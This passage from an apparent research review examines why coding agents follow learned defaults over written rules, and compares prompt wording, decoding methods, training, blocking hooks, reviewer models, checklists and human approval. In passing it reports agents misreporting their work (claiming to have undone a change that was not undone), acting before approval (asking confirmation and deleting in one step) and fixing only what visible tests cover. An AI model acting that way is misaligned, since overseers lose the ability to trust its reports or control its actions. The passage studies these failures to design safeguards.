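| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

Plain positive wording did as well as any other wording, but the results don't support a simple rule against negatives. "Do not fail to" is negative but did not lower scores. In a comparison with nine models, the models scored 36.7 per cent with the positive instruction "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", against 54.9 per cent with the short form. The instruction's length or its late mention of the number may explain the lower score.

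The effect of negative wording also depended on the constraint. When the answer had to include a keyword exactly once, accuracy fell from 77.4 per cent with positive wording to 44.3 with "avoid", mainly because models left the word out. When the answer had to be valid JSON with no other text, "avoid" did best, at 20.6 per cent against 13.1.

Five human judges understood all the forms in the table in much the same way, so a prompt that seems clear to a colleague may still work badly for the model. The tests compare wordings, but they don't show whether learned defaults overrode the instructions, because nobody measured what the models did without them. They also don't compare "use pnpm", "don't use npm" and "use pnpm, not npm", which are the options someone writing a context file has to choose between. Short positive wording that names the wanted tool early is a reasonable starting point,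 and 200 reruns of each version would show which works best for one project.

### Suppressing a response and preferring another

*ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also finds the gap between stopping an action and adopting a different one. It tests whether models change their behaviour after experience without a reminder. In some of its 300 items, a model sees a cue followed by a bad outcome over four turns, such as a tool that keeps failing. The cue returns after two turns of unrelated conversation, and the benchmark scores only the model's first action.

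Seventeen models averaged 17.6 per cent accuracy on tasks that required holding back a response and 75.0 per cent on tasks that required preferring one option over another. Models avoided jargon only 4 per cent of the time after a user had shown confusion at technical terms, but they learned to prefer a certain folder 72 per cent of the time. Five doctoral students in computer science got every item right.

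The inhibition and preference tasks differ in subject and probably in difficulty, which weakens the contrast between them. The three hardest categories in the benchmark average 17.7 per cent, so the inhibition score may come from those three alone. Models scored 45 per cent on avoiding a tool after bad experiences with it, which also seems to require inhibition. They also had to infer that they should avoid jargon, so failing to do so did not contradict an explicit instruction.

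Another part of the benchmark tests something closer to an override. It states a new rule, gives one to three examples, and then adds up to 15 turns of misleading material before the test. One rule reverses the usual order of a command's arguments, so the destination comes before the source. The best models followed such rules in 76 to 77 per cent of cases. Among the five best, accuracy was 93.8 per cent for surface formats and 60.0 per cent for procedures that combine several rules.

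External memory did not reliably help. Of three agents with added memory, one did better than its underlying model at following the new rules (60 against 51 per cent) and two did worse, one of them dropping from 51 to 27 per cent. Qin and colleagues suggest that retrieving stored text can interfere with applying a rule immediately. Pinned constraints differ because they are put back into the context word for word, without retrieval.

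### If-then plans

An *implementation intention*, a term from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, is a plan that ties a situation to an action, such as "If it is Monday at seven, I will go for a run." It is more specific than a goal such as "I will exercise more." In *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit*, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. About three-quarters of those who had also decided when and where to write the report finished it on time, compared with a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small intervention.

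If-then plans work because the "if" part makes the situation easier to notice and the "then" part makes the response start without deliberation. Such a plan works rather like a habit, but takes no practice to form. It can also compete with a real habit, up to a point. Webb, Sheeran and Luszczynska (2009), in *Planning to Break Unwanted Habits*, found that if-then plans helped people with weak or moderate smoking habits but not those with strong ones.

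A context file can use the same form:

- Bare rule: "This project uses pnpm."
- If-then rule: "If a task needs a new library, run `pnpm add` followed by its name."

No published experiment compares these two on models. The nearest result is in *Decision Context*, which found that agents complied better when their memory was written as directives, a pattern it calls the "Only Rules Rule". Adding background for the model to weigh did not improve compliance and could lead the model to second-guess the rules. This favours telling an agent what to do over describing the project, but it does not show whether the "if" matters.

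If-then wording may help models less than it helps people. Much of the human benefit comes from remembering the intention at the right moment, and a model with the rule in its context has nothing to remember. However, the if-then version puts the words "new library" next to `pnpm add`, which could make the rule more influential when a task mentions a new library. This is easy to test. The two versions should have the same length and both contain the full command, since otherwise a difference could come from the extra information.

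### Stating the goal before acting

Japanese train drivers point at a signal and call out its state before they act on it, a practice called *pointing and calling*. In a 1994 laboratory test at Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, people doing a simple task made 2.38 errors per 100 actions without it and 0.38 with it. Drivers have to look at a signal to call out its state, which interrupts a routine they could otherwise perform without paying attention.

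Jo's structured prompt asks the model for the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order (STAR, a format from job interviews). With it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving to the car wash in 17 of 20 runs, up from none. In all 17 correct answers, what the model wrote under "Task" was about getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about the person. Stating a goal helps when the statement contains the fact that decides the answer, not when it is made out of habit.

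The method proved fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, added the same four steps to the prompt of a real interview-coaching product, which had grown to more than 60 lines, and ran it on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Prompt | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Four steps in a 10-line prompt | 100 of 100 |
| Four steps in the 60-line prompt, one user profile | 0 of 20 |
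| Four steps in the 60-line prompt, another profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the steps, noticed that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving. An early answer can influence the reasoning that follows.

That example may not be typical, however. In the condition that scored zero, an automatic check found no response mentioning that the car had to be there. If answering too early had been the only problem, some of the later reasoning should have caught the requirement. The long prompt also limited most answers to between 30 and 60 words and had the model play a candidate in an interview, and either could have weakened the reasoning. Jo did not run Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so it is unclear how much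 of the perfect score came from the method and how much from the newer model. Whatever the cause, a reminder that works in a short test prompt still needs to be tested in the product's full prompt.

Developers can also write the statement for the model. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserts a reminder of the instructions at the start of the reasoning trace, and the model continues as if it had written the reminder itself. This improved the results of reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a standard instruction-following test, but most of the test's instructions, such as using no commas, are not selected to oppose a strong default. The method is the closest model equivalent of pointing and calling, but it requires access to the trace, which many providers don't allow.

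### Saying it twice

Repeating a prompt lets a language model process every word of the second copy with the whole prompt as context. In the first copy, the representation of an early word cannot include anything that comes later, because the model processes text from left to right.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. When the models answered directly, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and reduced it in none. The largest gains were on artificial tasks, such as finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the extra length did not cause the gains.

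The benefit of repetition nearly vanished with step-by-step reasoning (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, where repeating the question added 3.09 points on average when the prompt demanded a direct answer and 0.67 with default prompts. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by restating the request, so they may already get this benefit.

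None of these tests set an instruction against a default. They show that repetition helps models find and connect information, but in an override the instruction is already in the context and the model follows its default anyway. For an agent that reasons before each command, repeating the pnpm line adds few tokens and is probably harmless, but there is little reason to expect it to help much.

### Context-aware decoding

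If an instruction moves the odds in the right direction but not far enough, a program can exaggerate the movement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Trusting Your Evidence*, under the name *context-aware decoding*. At each token, the program runs the model twice, once with the relevant piece of context and once without it, and combines the two scores:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the context − α × score without it

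The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In terms of log-odds, if the default starts at D and the instruction is worth W, then:

adjusted log-odds of the default = (1 + α)(D − W) − αD = D − (1 + α)W

The method multiplies the instruction's effect on the log-odds by 1 + α. Suppose the log-odds of npm are +5 without the pnpm line, and the line lowers them by 4.

| α | Adjusted log-odds of npm | npm chosen |
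|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 − 4 = +1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5% |

The formula also shows that the method won't help if an instruction has no effect, and will strengthen the unwanted effect if the instruction backfires, as some of Rana's bans did.

Shi and colleagues reported that the method improved scores on Memo Trap, the test with altered quotations. It also nearly tripled the score of LLaMA-30B, a 2023 model, on questions where the accompanying passage contradicts a memorised fact.

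Han Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) later showed in *AdaCAD* that a fixed α can lower accuracy when the passage and the model's memory agree, because it exaggerates differences that needed no correction. Their version adjusts α at each token, making it larger when the two sets of probabilities differ more. It did better overall than the fixed version on question answering and summaries.

A related approach works inside the model. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) raises the model's attention to the instruction's tokens by a constant amount, so that the instruction has more influence relative to the rest of the prompt.

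Both approaches need access that most commercial services don't provide, and running the model twice roughly doubles the computation. For a team with its own open model, context-aware decoding is attractive because it can amplify a single line of the context file. But amplifying that line affects every token the agent writes, not only the choice of package manager, so the team should also check the quality of the rest of the output.

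### Training against convention

Practice strengthens a habit even if the habit later proves wrong. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, trained people for 2,100 trials to search for letters from one half of the alphabet among letters from the other half, then swapped the two halves. People needed nearly 1,000 trials after the swap just to perform as well as they had as beginners.

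Ordinary training on mathematics might have a similar effect. It rewards correct answers to normal problems, for which the familiar method is right, so it does not penalise a model for ignoring an unusual condition. Jang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. On the altered AIME problems, the parent model solved 51 per cent and four of the five versions solved 33 to 44 per cent. The fifth solved only 5 per cent, which is so low that something other than habit is probably responsible.

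In other comparisons from the same study, however, two of the five versions scored slightly higher than their parent on the altered MATH500 problems, and two of the three trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than it did on altered AIME. Training on normal problems can therefore make a model more rigid but also better at mathematics, and the balance between these effects varies.

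If learned defaults come from practice, training on unconventional tasks should help models override them. Jerry Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, trained models on classification examples in which arbitrary symbols replaced the natural labels. A favourable film review might be labelled "foo" instead of "positive", so the model could do the task only by using the examples in the prompt. They then tested the models on prompts with reversed labels, in which good reviews were marked "negative". Models of three sizes, up to 540 billion parameters, followed the reversed labels 26 to 34 percentage points more often than before the training. The training contained no reversed labels, which suggests that the models learned something more general than a new set of answers.

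A model trained to take every odd instruction at face value may also take errors at face value. If a developer types "install it with pnmp", the model should use pnpm, not search for a tool called pnmp. The literal-reading warning lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on ordinary problems by 37 points, which shows how large the harm can be, although that drop came from a prompt and not from training.

The obvious safeguard is to mix the training examples. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Daliang Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) trained models on passages that contradicted known facts and on irrelevant passages. The right answer was the one in the passage in the first case and the one the model had memorised in the second. The models got better at following relevant passages and disregarding irrelevant ones. For instructions, a comparable set would contain deliberate departures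 from convention, plain typing errors, and unclear cases in which the agent should ask. The test afterwards needs all three as well, because a model that had merely learned to distrust the usual answer would score well on altered tasks alone. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to distrust the usual answer when a question had no hidden requirement.

### How the predictions compare with the results

These conclusions are provisional because most of the experiments use one or a few models, and hardly any involve an agent on a long task. None of the remedies eliminated errors except in short prompts, so an instruction that an agent must never break also needs a check outside the model.

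| Prediction from research on people | Result from models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for care do little | A "think carefully" prompt left the car-wash score at 0 of 20. Warnings about a specific kind of error added up to 13 points | Mostly holds |
| A cue at the point of choice helps | A repeated instruction cut inbox deletions from 30 to 13 in 100 sessions | Likely, but nobody has tested timing alone |
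| Making the unusual case look unusual helps | The original problem as an example added 5 points, and a matched example added 14 on problems without a solution | Holds weakly |
| Replacing an action is easier than suppressing it | 75.0% on preference tasks and 17.6% on inhibition tasks, but the tasks differ. Positive wording usually did better, with exceptions | Suggestive |
| If-then plans beat bare intentions | None | Untested |
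| Stating the intended action helps | The car-wash score rose from 0 to 17 of 20 in a short prompt. With a newer model and a long prompt, it was 0 and 6 of 20 | Holds in short prompts |
| Practice strengthens the practised habit | Training on normal mathematics gave mixed results. Training with arbitrary labels added 26 to 34 points on reversed ones | Holds for unconventional practice, unclear for ordinary training |

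## Blocking and catching the default action

Better wording and training make overrides rarer, but an agent that makes hundreds of choices will still produce some. Engineers who design equipment usually assume that users will make slips, so they try to ensure that a slip has no effect or is noticed immediately. Developers can do the same for agents, at least for rules that a program can check.

### Forcing functions and mistake-proofing

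In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), Norman described three kinds of forcing function. An *interlock* makes steps happen in the right order, as when a microwave oven won't run until its door is shut. A *lock-in* keeps an operation going until it is safe to stop. A word processor, for example, stays open until the user has decided what to do with unsaved work. A *lockout* keeps people away from a dangerous place or action. Some buildings have a gate across the stairs at ground level so that people running down from a fire don't continue into the basement.

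Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer, developed a similar idea for factories under the name *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing. In 1961 he visited a plant where workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. He had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was left in the dish, the worker could see that the switch was missing one before passing it on. Shingo distinguished devices that stop the work from devices that only give a warning.

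Most of these have an equivalent for agents.

| Device | What happens | Nearest human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output | The program that picks tokens rules out the forbidden ones | Lockout |
| Missing tool | npm is not installed on the agent's machine | Lockout |
| Check before a command | The command runs only if it meets the rule | Lockout, or an interlock if the rule requires an earlier step |
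| Check before finishing | The agent cannot end its task until it has run the tests | Lock-in |
| Linter or test after an edit | An error message follows the faulty edit | Shingo's dish |
| Automatic replacement | A program swaps an outdated call for the new one | Automatic spelling correction |

Developers usually build the checks as *hooks*, commands that the scaffolding runs at fixed points in the agent's loop. The model does not control whether they run. *YUL* (2026) explains that when a hook blocks a tool call, the model receives the hook's message instead of the result and can try again.

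Some checks work better after the action than before it. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that writes mathematical proofs about programs. Hooks reject banned constructs before the agent can write them to the file, but the style linter runs only at the end of a turn, so that the model can find a working proof first. A rule to use pnpm is better enforced before the action, because undoing an npm install is more trouble than preventing it, but an indentation check can wait until the end of the turn.

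### Removing the default

The most direct way to block a default is *grammar-constrained decoding*, which uses a formal grammar to restrict what the model can write. At each step, a parser works out which tokens the grammar allows next, and the program sets the probability of every other token to zero. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, generated such grammars from the documentation of Python libraries to stop models from calling functions that do not exist. The method requires control over how the program picks tokens, so it suits teams that run their own models.

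Uninstalling npm from the agent's machine is cruder and available to everyone. But taking away the default does not determine what replaces it. In the invented example from the section on confirming an override, the agent without a pnpm line ran npm 184 times in 200, yarn 10 times and pnpm 6 times. If npm becomes impossible and the other choices keep their relative proportions, then:

share of yarn = 10 / (10 + 6) = 62.5 per cent

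The agent would now usually pick a different wrong tool. With the pnpm line in place, the same calculation gives pnpm 176 of the remaining 182 choices, or 97 per cent. A lockout can therefore supplement the instruction but is a poor substitute for it.

### From a written rule to a blocked command

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that turns the sentences of a context file into executable checks. For example, the instructions for Microsoft's code editor VS Code include "NEVER use `npm run compile`". When an agent tries that command, the check blocks the command, quotes the rule, and names the build output the agent should look at instead.

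A team can build the same thing by hand for the pnpm rule:

1. **Find the scope.** Suppose "Use pnpm, not npm" stands under the heading "Frontend" in the context file. The check should then apply only in the frontend folder. ContextCov keeps the headings above each rule for this reason.
2. **Choose the moment.** The check runs whenever the agent proposes a shell command in that folder.
3. **Define a violation.** The check splits the line into separate commands and reads the program name and first argument of each. If the program is `npm` and the argument is `install`, `i`, `add` or `ci`, the command breaks the rule.
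4. **Write the message.** "Blocked: the frontend uses pnpm. To add a library, run `pnpm add` followed by its name."
5. **Let the agent retry.** It receives the message where it expected npm's output, and proposes `pnpm add dayjs`.

Before relying on the check, the team should run it on commands with known answers.

| Proposed command | Right result | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| `npm install dayjs` | Block | Missing the plain case |
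| `pnpm install` | Allow | Searching for the text "npm install", which this command contains |
| `cd frontend && npm i dayjs` | Block | Reading only the first command, or only the long form |
| `npm view dayjs version` | Allow | Banning every use of npm, including harmless lookups |
| `git commit -m "Replace npm install"` | Allow | Reacting to a mention of the command |
| `bash setup.sh`, where the script runs `npm install` | Block | Reading only what the agent typed |

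A hook that reads the proposed text will miss the last case. ContextCov places a small stand-in program, or *shim*, where the operating system looks for npm, so the check also covers calls from inside a script.

This testing matters even more for automatically written checks. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model derive rules from an agent's recorded sessions, then replayed the sessions to see what each rule would have blocked. In an early attempt, the model received only failed sessions, and its rule wrongly blocked actions in 61.4 per cent of successful sessions. On new sessions, rules that had passed the replay test blocked useful actions about 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23.1 per cent for rules that had failed it.

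### The same rule as text and as a check

Four studies from 2026 compare a rule in the prompt with the same or much the same rule enforced by a program.

In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) simulated users who habitually prefer one of six tools for a type of job. A small statistical module learned these preferences from feedback. In one version, the prompt for Qwen3-30B-Instruct included the module's estimates and a rule to pick the tool with the highest percentage unless the user named another. In the other, the module picked the tool itself, and the model only checked whether the user had named one.

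Gan and colleagues tried four wordings of the prompt, and the model broke the rule on 61 to 87 per cent of the requests that named no tool. The firmest wording told the model to follow the rule "exactly, no exceptions", but it still chose a different tool on 68.8 per cent of these requests. That wording also reduced the model's accuracy in obeying users who did name a tool, from 96.4 to 89.2 per cent. The rates of rule-breaking include every departure from the rule, whether or not the model picked its usual tool, so some may not be overrides.

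Zhao and colleagues tested agents in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. One ScienceWorld rule requires the agent to select the thermometer before the object it is testing, because the wrong order can end the task immediately. Stating the learned rules in the prompt hardly changed how often agents broke them.

Sharma ran coding agents on 300 software repair tasks from 12 projects and allowed each method up to five rounds of feedback. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, started from corrections that real users had given to coding agents, and tested six models on 29 preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files. In one setup the relevant preferences were plain text, while in another they had explicit conditions and criteria, which a checker applied as the agent worked.

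| Study | Rule broken, text only | Rule broken, enforced or checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues, firmest prompt | 68.8% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ScienceWorld | 70% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues, WebShop | 39% | 1% |
| Sharma | 33.0% | 11.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 46.0% | 29.9% |

The first three rows look more impressive than they are. Gan and colleagues' module cannot depart from its own top choice, and Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guard that did the blocking, so figures at or near zero follow almost automatically. What the experiments really had to establish was whether the agents then did better work. They did: scores rose by about 10 points out of 100 on ScienceWorld and 8 on WebShop, and accuracy in the tool-choice study was 45.6 per cent with the module against 31.0 per cent with the firmest prompt. (The simulated users varied their choices, so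 no method could have come close to 100.)

The last two rows are closer to ordinary coding work, where the agent has to repair what the check finds. The gains there are smaller, and some violations remain. Zhou and colleagues changed the form of the rules as well as checking them, so the checking may not account for all of the gain.

Enforcement can also do harm when the rule doesn't fit the request, so a rule that should give way to what the user says is a bad candidate for a hard block. Gan and colleagues varied the share of requests that described the wanted tool without naming it. When all of them did, a model with no information about the user was right 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for the separate module. The module was more accurate when a third of the requests or fewer contained such a description.

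### The message that comes with the block

In another ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, Zhao and colleagues separated the effect of blocking a violation from that of explaining the rule. Showing the agent the rule at the moment of the violation, without blocking the action, raised the score by 5.65 points but did not stop all violations. Blocking the action and showing the message raised it by 8.63 points. The block makes the agent comply, and the message helps it choose a useful next action.

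The message helps much more in some settings than in others. After a guard fired, the agent had two retries with the exact rule in its prompt. It complied within those retries 85 to 88 per cent of the time on WebShop, but only 33 to 35 per cent on ScienceWorld. A team that adds a hook should therefore track what happens after a block, because an agent that proposes npm three times in a row has been blocked each time but has made no progress on its task.

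A hook can also help by reminding an agent of a rule at the right time, without enforcing it. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a hook that searches an agent's recent messages for signs that it is about to submit its work, such as "the fix is complete". If the agent has not run the failing test, the hook reminds it to. The prompt already contained this rule, yet adding the hook raised the success rate from 62.5 to 72.5 per cent on the tasks used to develop the scaffolding. The gain on new tasks may be smaller.

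### Replacing outdated calls automatically

A program can also correct the default action instead of rejecting it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested this with a list of outdated Python calls and their replacements. When a model's output contained a call from the list, the program deleted that call and everything after it, inserted the new name, and had the model continue from there. Across six small open models, 85 to 99.6 per cent of the corrected lines used the new call. Instructing the model in a code comment to use the new call was less reliable, at 26 to 97 per cent across a slightly larger set of models.

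A line can use the new name and still be wrong. Between 31 and 48 per cent of the corrected lines matched the original programmer's code exactly. The others often had wrong arguments or return values, though some may still have worked. In one failure, the program replaced `tf.saved_model.loader.load` with `tf.saved_model.load`, and the model then added `_meta_graph_def`, which produced the name of a function that does not exist.

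Liu, He and colleagues (2026) raise other objections in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*. Each correction requires an extra model call, adds a delay and leaves the model's default unchanged. A single fixed replacement can also be too narrow. When they sampled five continuations of code that checks whether an object is close to its goal, one used the outdated `torch.norm`, one used its official successor, and three took other reasonable approaches. They therefore favour training that makes the old call less likely without prescribing a successor. In tests on three small models, the best of eight such methods suppressed outdated calls while mostly preserving other behaviour. However, calls that had become outdated after a model's training data ended, which are the ones a team is most likely to need to fix, were much harder to remove.

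Automatic replacement is safest when the old and new commands differ only in name. Replacing `npm install` with `pnpm add` works when the command names a library, but `npm install` alone installs everything the project lists, and its equivalent is `pnpm install`. Rejecting the command with a message leaves the choice of replacement to the model, which has the context of the task.

### What a check cannot express

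A program can check a rule only if it can read the evidence. ContextCov uses programs to check commands, code patterns and the direction of dependencies between modules. But VS Code's instructions forbid a component from using another component's storage keys just to change that other component, and a program can't detect this from file names and imports. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model, which issues a warning but does not block. Zhou and colleagues' system similarly keeps some rules as guidance only, and leaves a rule inactive when its meaning is unclear.

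Automated checks often miss even errors that look mechanical. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran Pyright, a tool that examines Python code without running it, on the output of six mostly older models. It flagged 55 to 70 per cent of the faulty answers on one benchmark and 16 to 41 per cent on another. After reading the errors by hand, they estimated that such tools could catch at most 48.5 to 77 per cent. These tools cannot detect a call that uses an existing function and valid arguments but does the wrong thing. The altered riddles from earlier sections are an extreme case, because a check would have to contain the answer.

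Tests catch more because they run the code, but an agent may fix only what the test covers. On Misra and colleagues' library-version problems, GPT-4.1 mini received the error from one visible test and tried again. Its success rate on the visible test rose from 50 to 79 per cent. The gain on the hidden tests was smaller, so the gap between the two scores roughly doubled.

When Zhao and colleagues combined many rules with overlapping scopes, the guards blocked about half of all actions, up from 35 per cent with each task's own rules. They also tested AgentSpec, an earlier guard system whose rules a model writes in advance. The agent using it completed none of the WebShop tasks, while a standard agent with no guard completed 12 per cent. It seems sensible to enforce the few rules that agents actually break, as Voria and colleagues recommend. They also advise choosing the checks separately for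 each combination of context file and agent.

### Who notices an error

When a rule can't be written as a check, someone or something has to notice the error. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason gives three ways this happens: people monitor their own actions, something in the environment stops them, or another person tells them. In *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), Sellen sorted errors from a diary study in a similar way. People noticed some errors from the action itself, some from its outcome, and some only when something prevented them from continuing.

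Slips are easier to catch than mistakes, because the person still has the right intention to compare with the action. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, so actions that follow it look right. Reason describes a 1984 study by David Woods of simulated emergencies in nuclear power stations. The crews caught about half of their own slips in carrying out actions, but none of their misdiagnoses. It was mostly people new to the situation who noticed those.

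Nobody seems to have measured how often models catch their own overrides, counting slips and mistakes separately. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In Sharma's comparison, agents that had a model reflect on whether their work met the rules complied 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 67.0 per cent for agents that simply had the rules in the prompt. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Models that could correct the error in the user's message often left it uncorrected in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models could correct themselves but did not start to. The errors and most of the models were simpler than those in current agent work.

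A specific question works better than a general request to reflect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected its car-wash answer when Jo asked how the car would get washed. The equivalent for an agent would be to ask which package manager the last command used and which one the context file requires. Comparing the two answers can expose a mistake even when the agent would have answered "yes" to "Did you follow the instructions?"

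### Reviewers with the same default

Teams often have a second model review the first one's work. If the agent breaks a rule in a share p of cases and the reviewer misses a share m of those violations, then violations get through in p × m of cases. With p at 9 per cent and m at 20 per cent, that is 1.8 per cent. But a reviewer with the same default as the agent may fail to flag npm. If m is 80 per cent, violations get through in 7.2 per cent of cases, not much less than the 9 per cent without review.

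There is some reason to expect a reviewing model to share the agent's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one large set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. GPT-4o also tended to dispute the altered school problems it was marking, which again suggests shared errors. Neither finding shows how often a reviewer misses an override in an agent's work.

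The information a reviewer receives probably matters as much as which model it is. A reviewer that receives only the code change can't check it against the pnpm rule. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, gave their reviewing model the current library documentation and the results of compiling the code, then returned its objections to the model that wrote the code. Together with documentation for the writing model, this cut library errors by 38 to 55 per cent across five models. GPT-5's uses of outdated libraries fell from 49 to 31 over 300 tasks, and Mistral's from 102 to 40. For DeepSeek-V3, total errors rose from 114 to 149 when they removed the reviewer and to 177 when they removed the documentation search.

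By contrast, Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked o3-mini to judge whether code would run, without running it. It caught 6 to 73 per cent of the faulty answers, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote them. A team can measure a particular reviewer's catch rate by planting known overrides among correct changes and counting how many it reports. The planted errors should be the agent's own habitual ones, because a reviewer's success with random bugs is of little use for estimating m for npm.

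### Checklists

Checklists are an easy way to make people look again at a critical moment. The best-known evidence comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) describe introducing a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Staff confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

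Ontario then had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with a similar number after it. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation.

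The two results can both be right. Both studies compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the early benefit. Ontario also started from lower rates, with less room to improve. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals later found that complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent after staff were trained to use the list. One plausible explanation is that a checklist works when a team uses it to check something, but that ordering staff to complete it can lead them to fill in the form without checking.

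If an agent's checklist ends with "Confirm that you used the right package manager", the agent can write "Confirmed" without looking. An item that requires evidence, such as "List the lock files that changed in this commit", is harder to complete without checking. Better still, the scaffolding can list the files itself and show the model the result, so the check doesn't depend on the agent. No published trial seems to have compared these versions on agents.

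### Undo and human approval

An error caught late does less harm if it can be undone. With version control, a team can return every tracked file to its state before a coding agent's session. The program should restore the files rather than the agent, because in one of the user reports described earlier, an agent claimed to have undone a change when it had not. A team can restore a configuration file this way, but it cannot recall an email or take back a payment.

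For those actions, the remaining safeguard is a person's approval, and the scaffolding has to enforce it by holding the command until the user answers. Otherwise, an agent can ask for confirmation and delete in the same step, as one did in the inbox experiment.

Approval also fails when people are asked for it too often. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about drug orders, and found that doctors dismissed between 49 and 96 per cent of the warnings. Many dismissals were justified because the warnings were irrelevant to the patient. But repeatedly dismissing irrelevant warnings makes clicking "continue" a habit, so doctors dismiss the rare important warning too.

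Simple arithmetic shows how this happens even with a good detector. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's actions break a rule, and a check flags 95 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the correct ones. In 10,000 actions:

- real violations flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95
- correct actions flagged = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
- share of alerts that are real = 95 / 590 = 16 per cent

A person who handles these alerts will find that five in six are false. If the check instead returns its message to the agent, a false alarm leads to one retry, and no person has to review it. People then need to approve only actions that are both hard to undo and beyond what a program can judge, such as deleting a customer's data or sending a message in the user's name. The request should show the exact action and the relevant rule, because a person who sees only "Allow this command?" has to rely on habit too.
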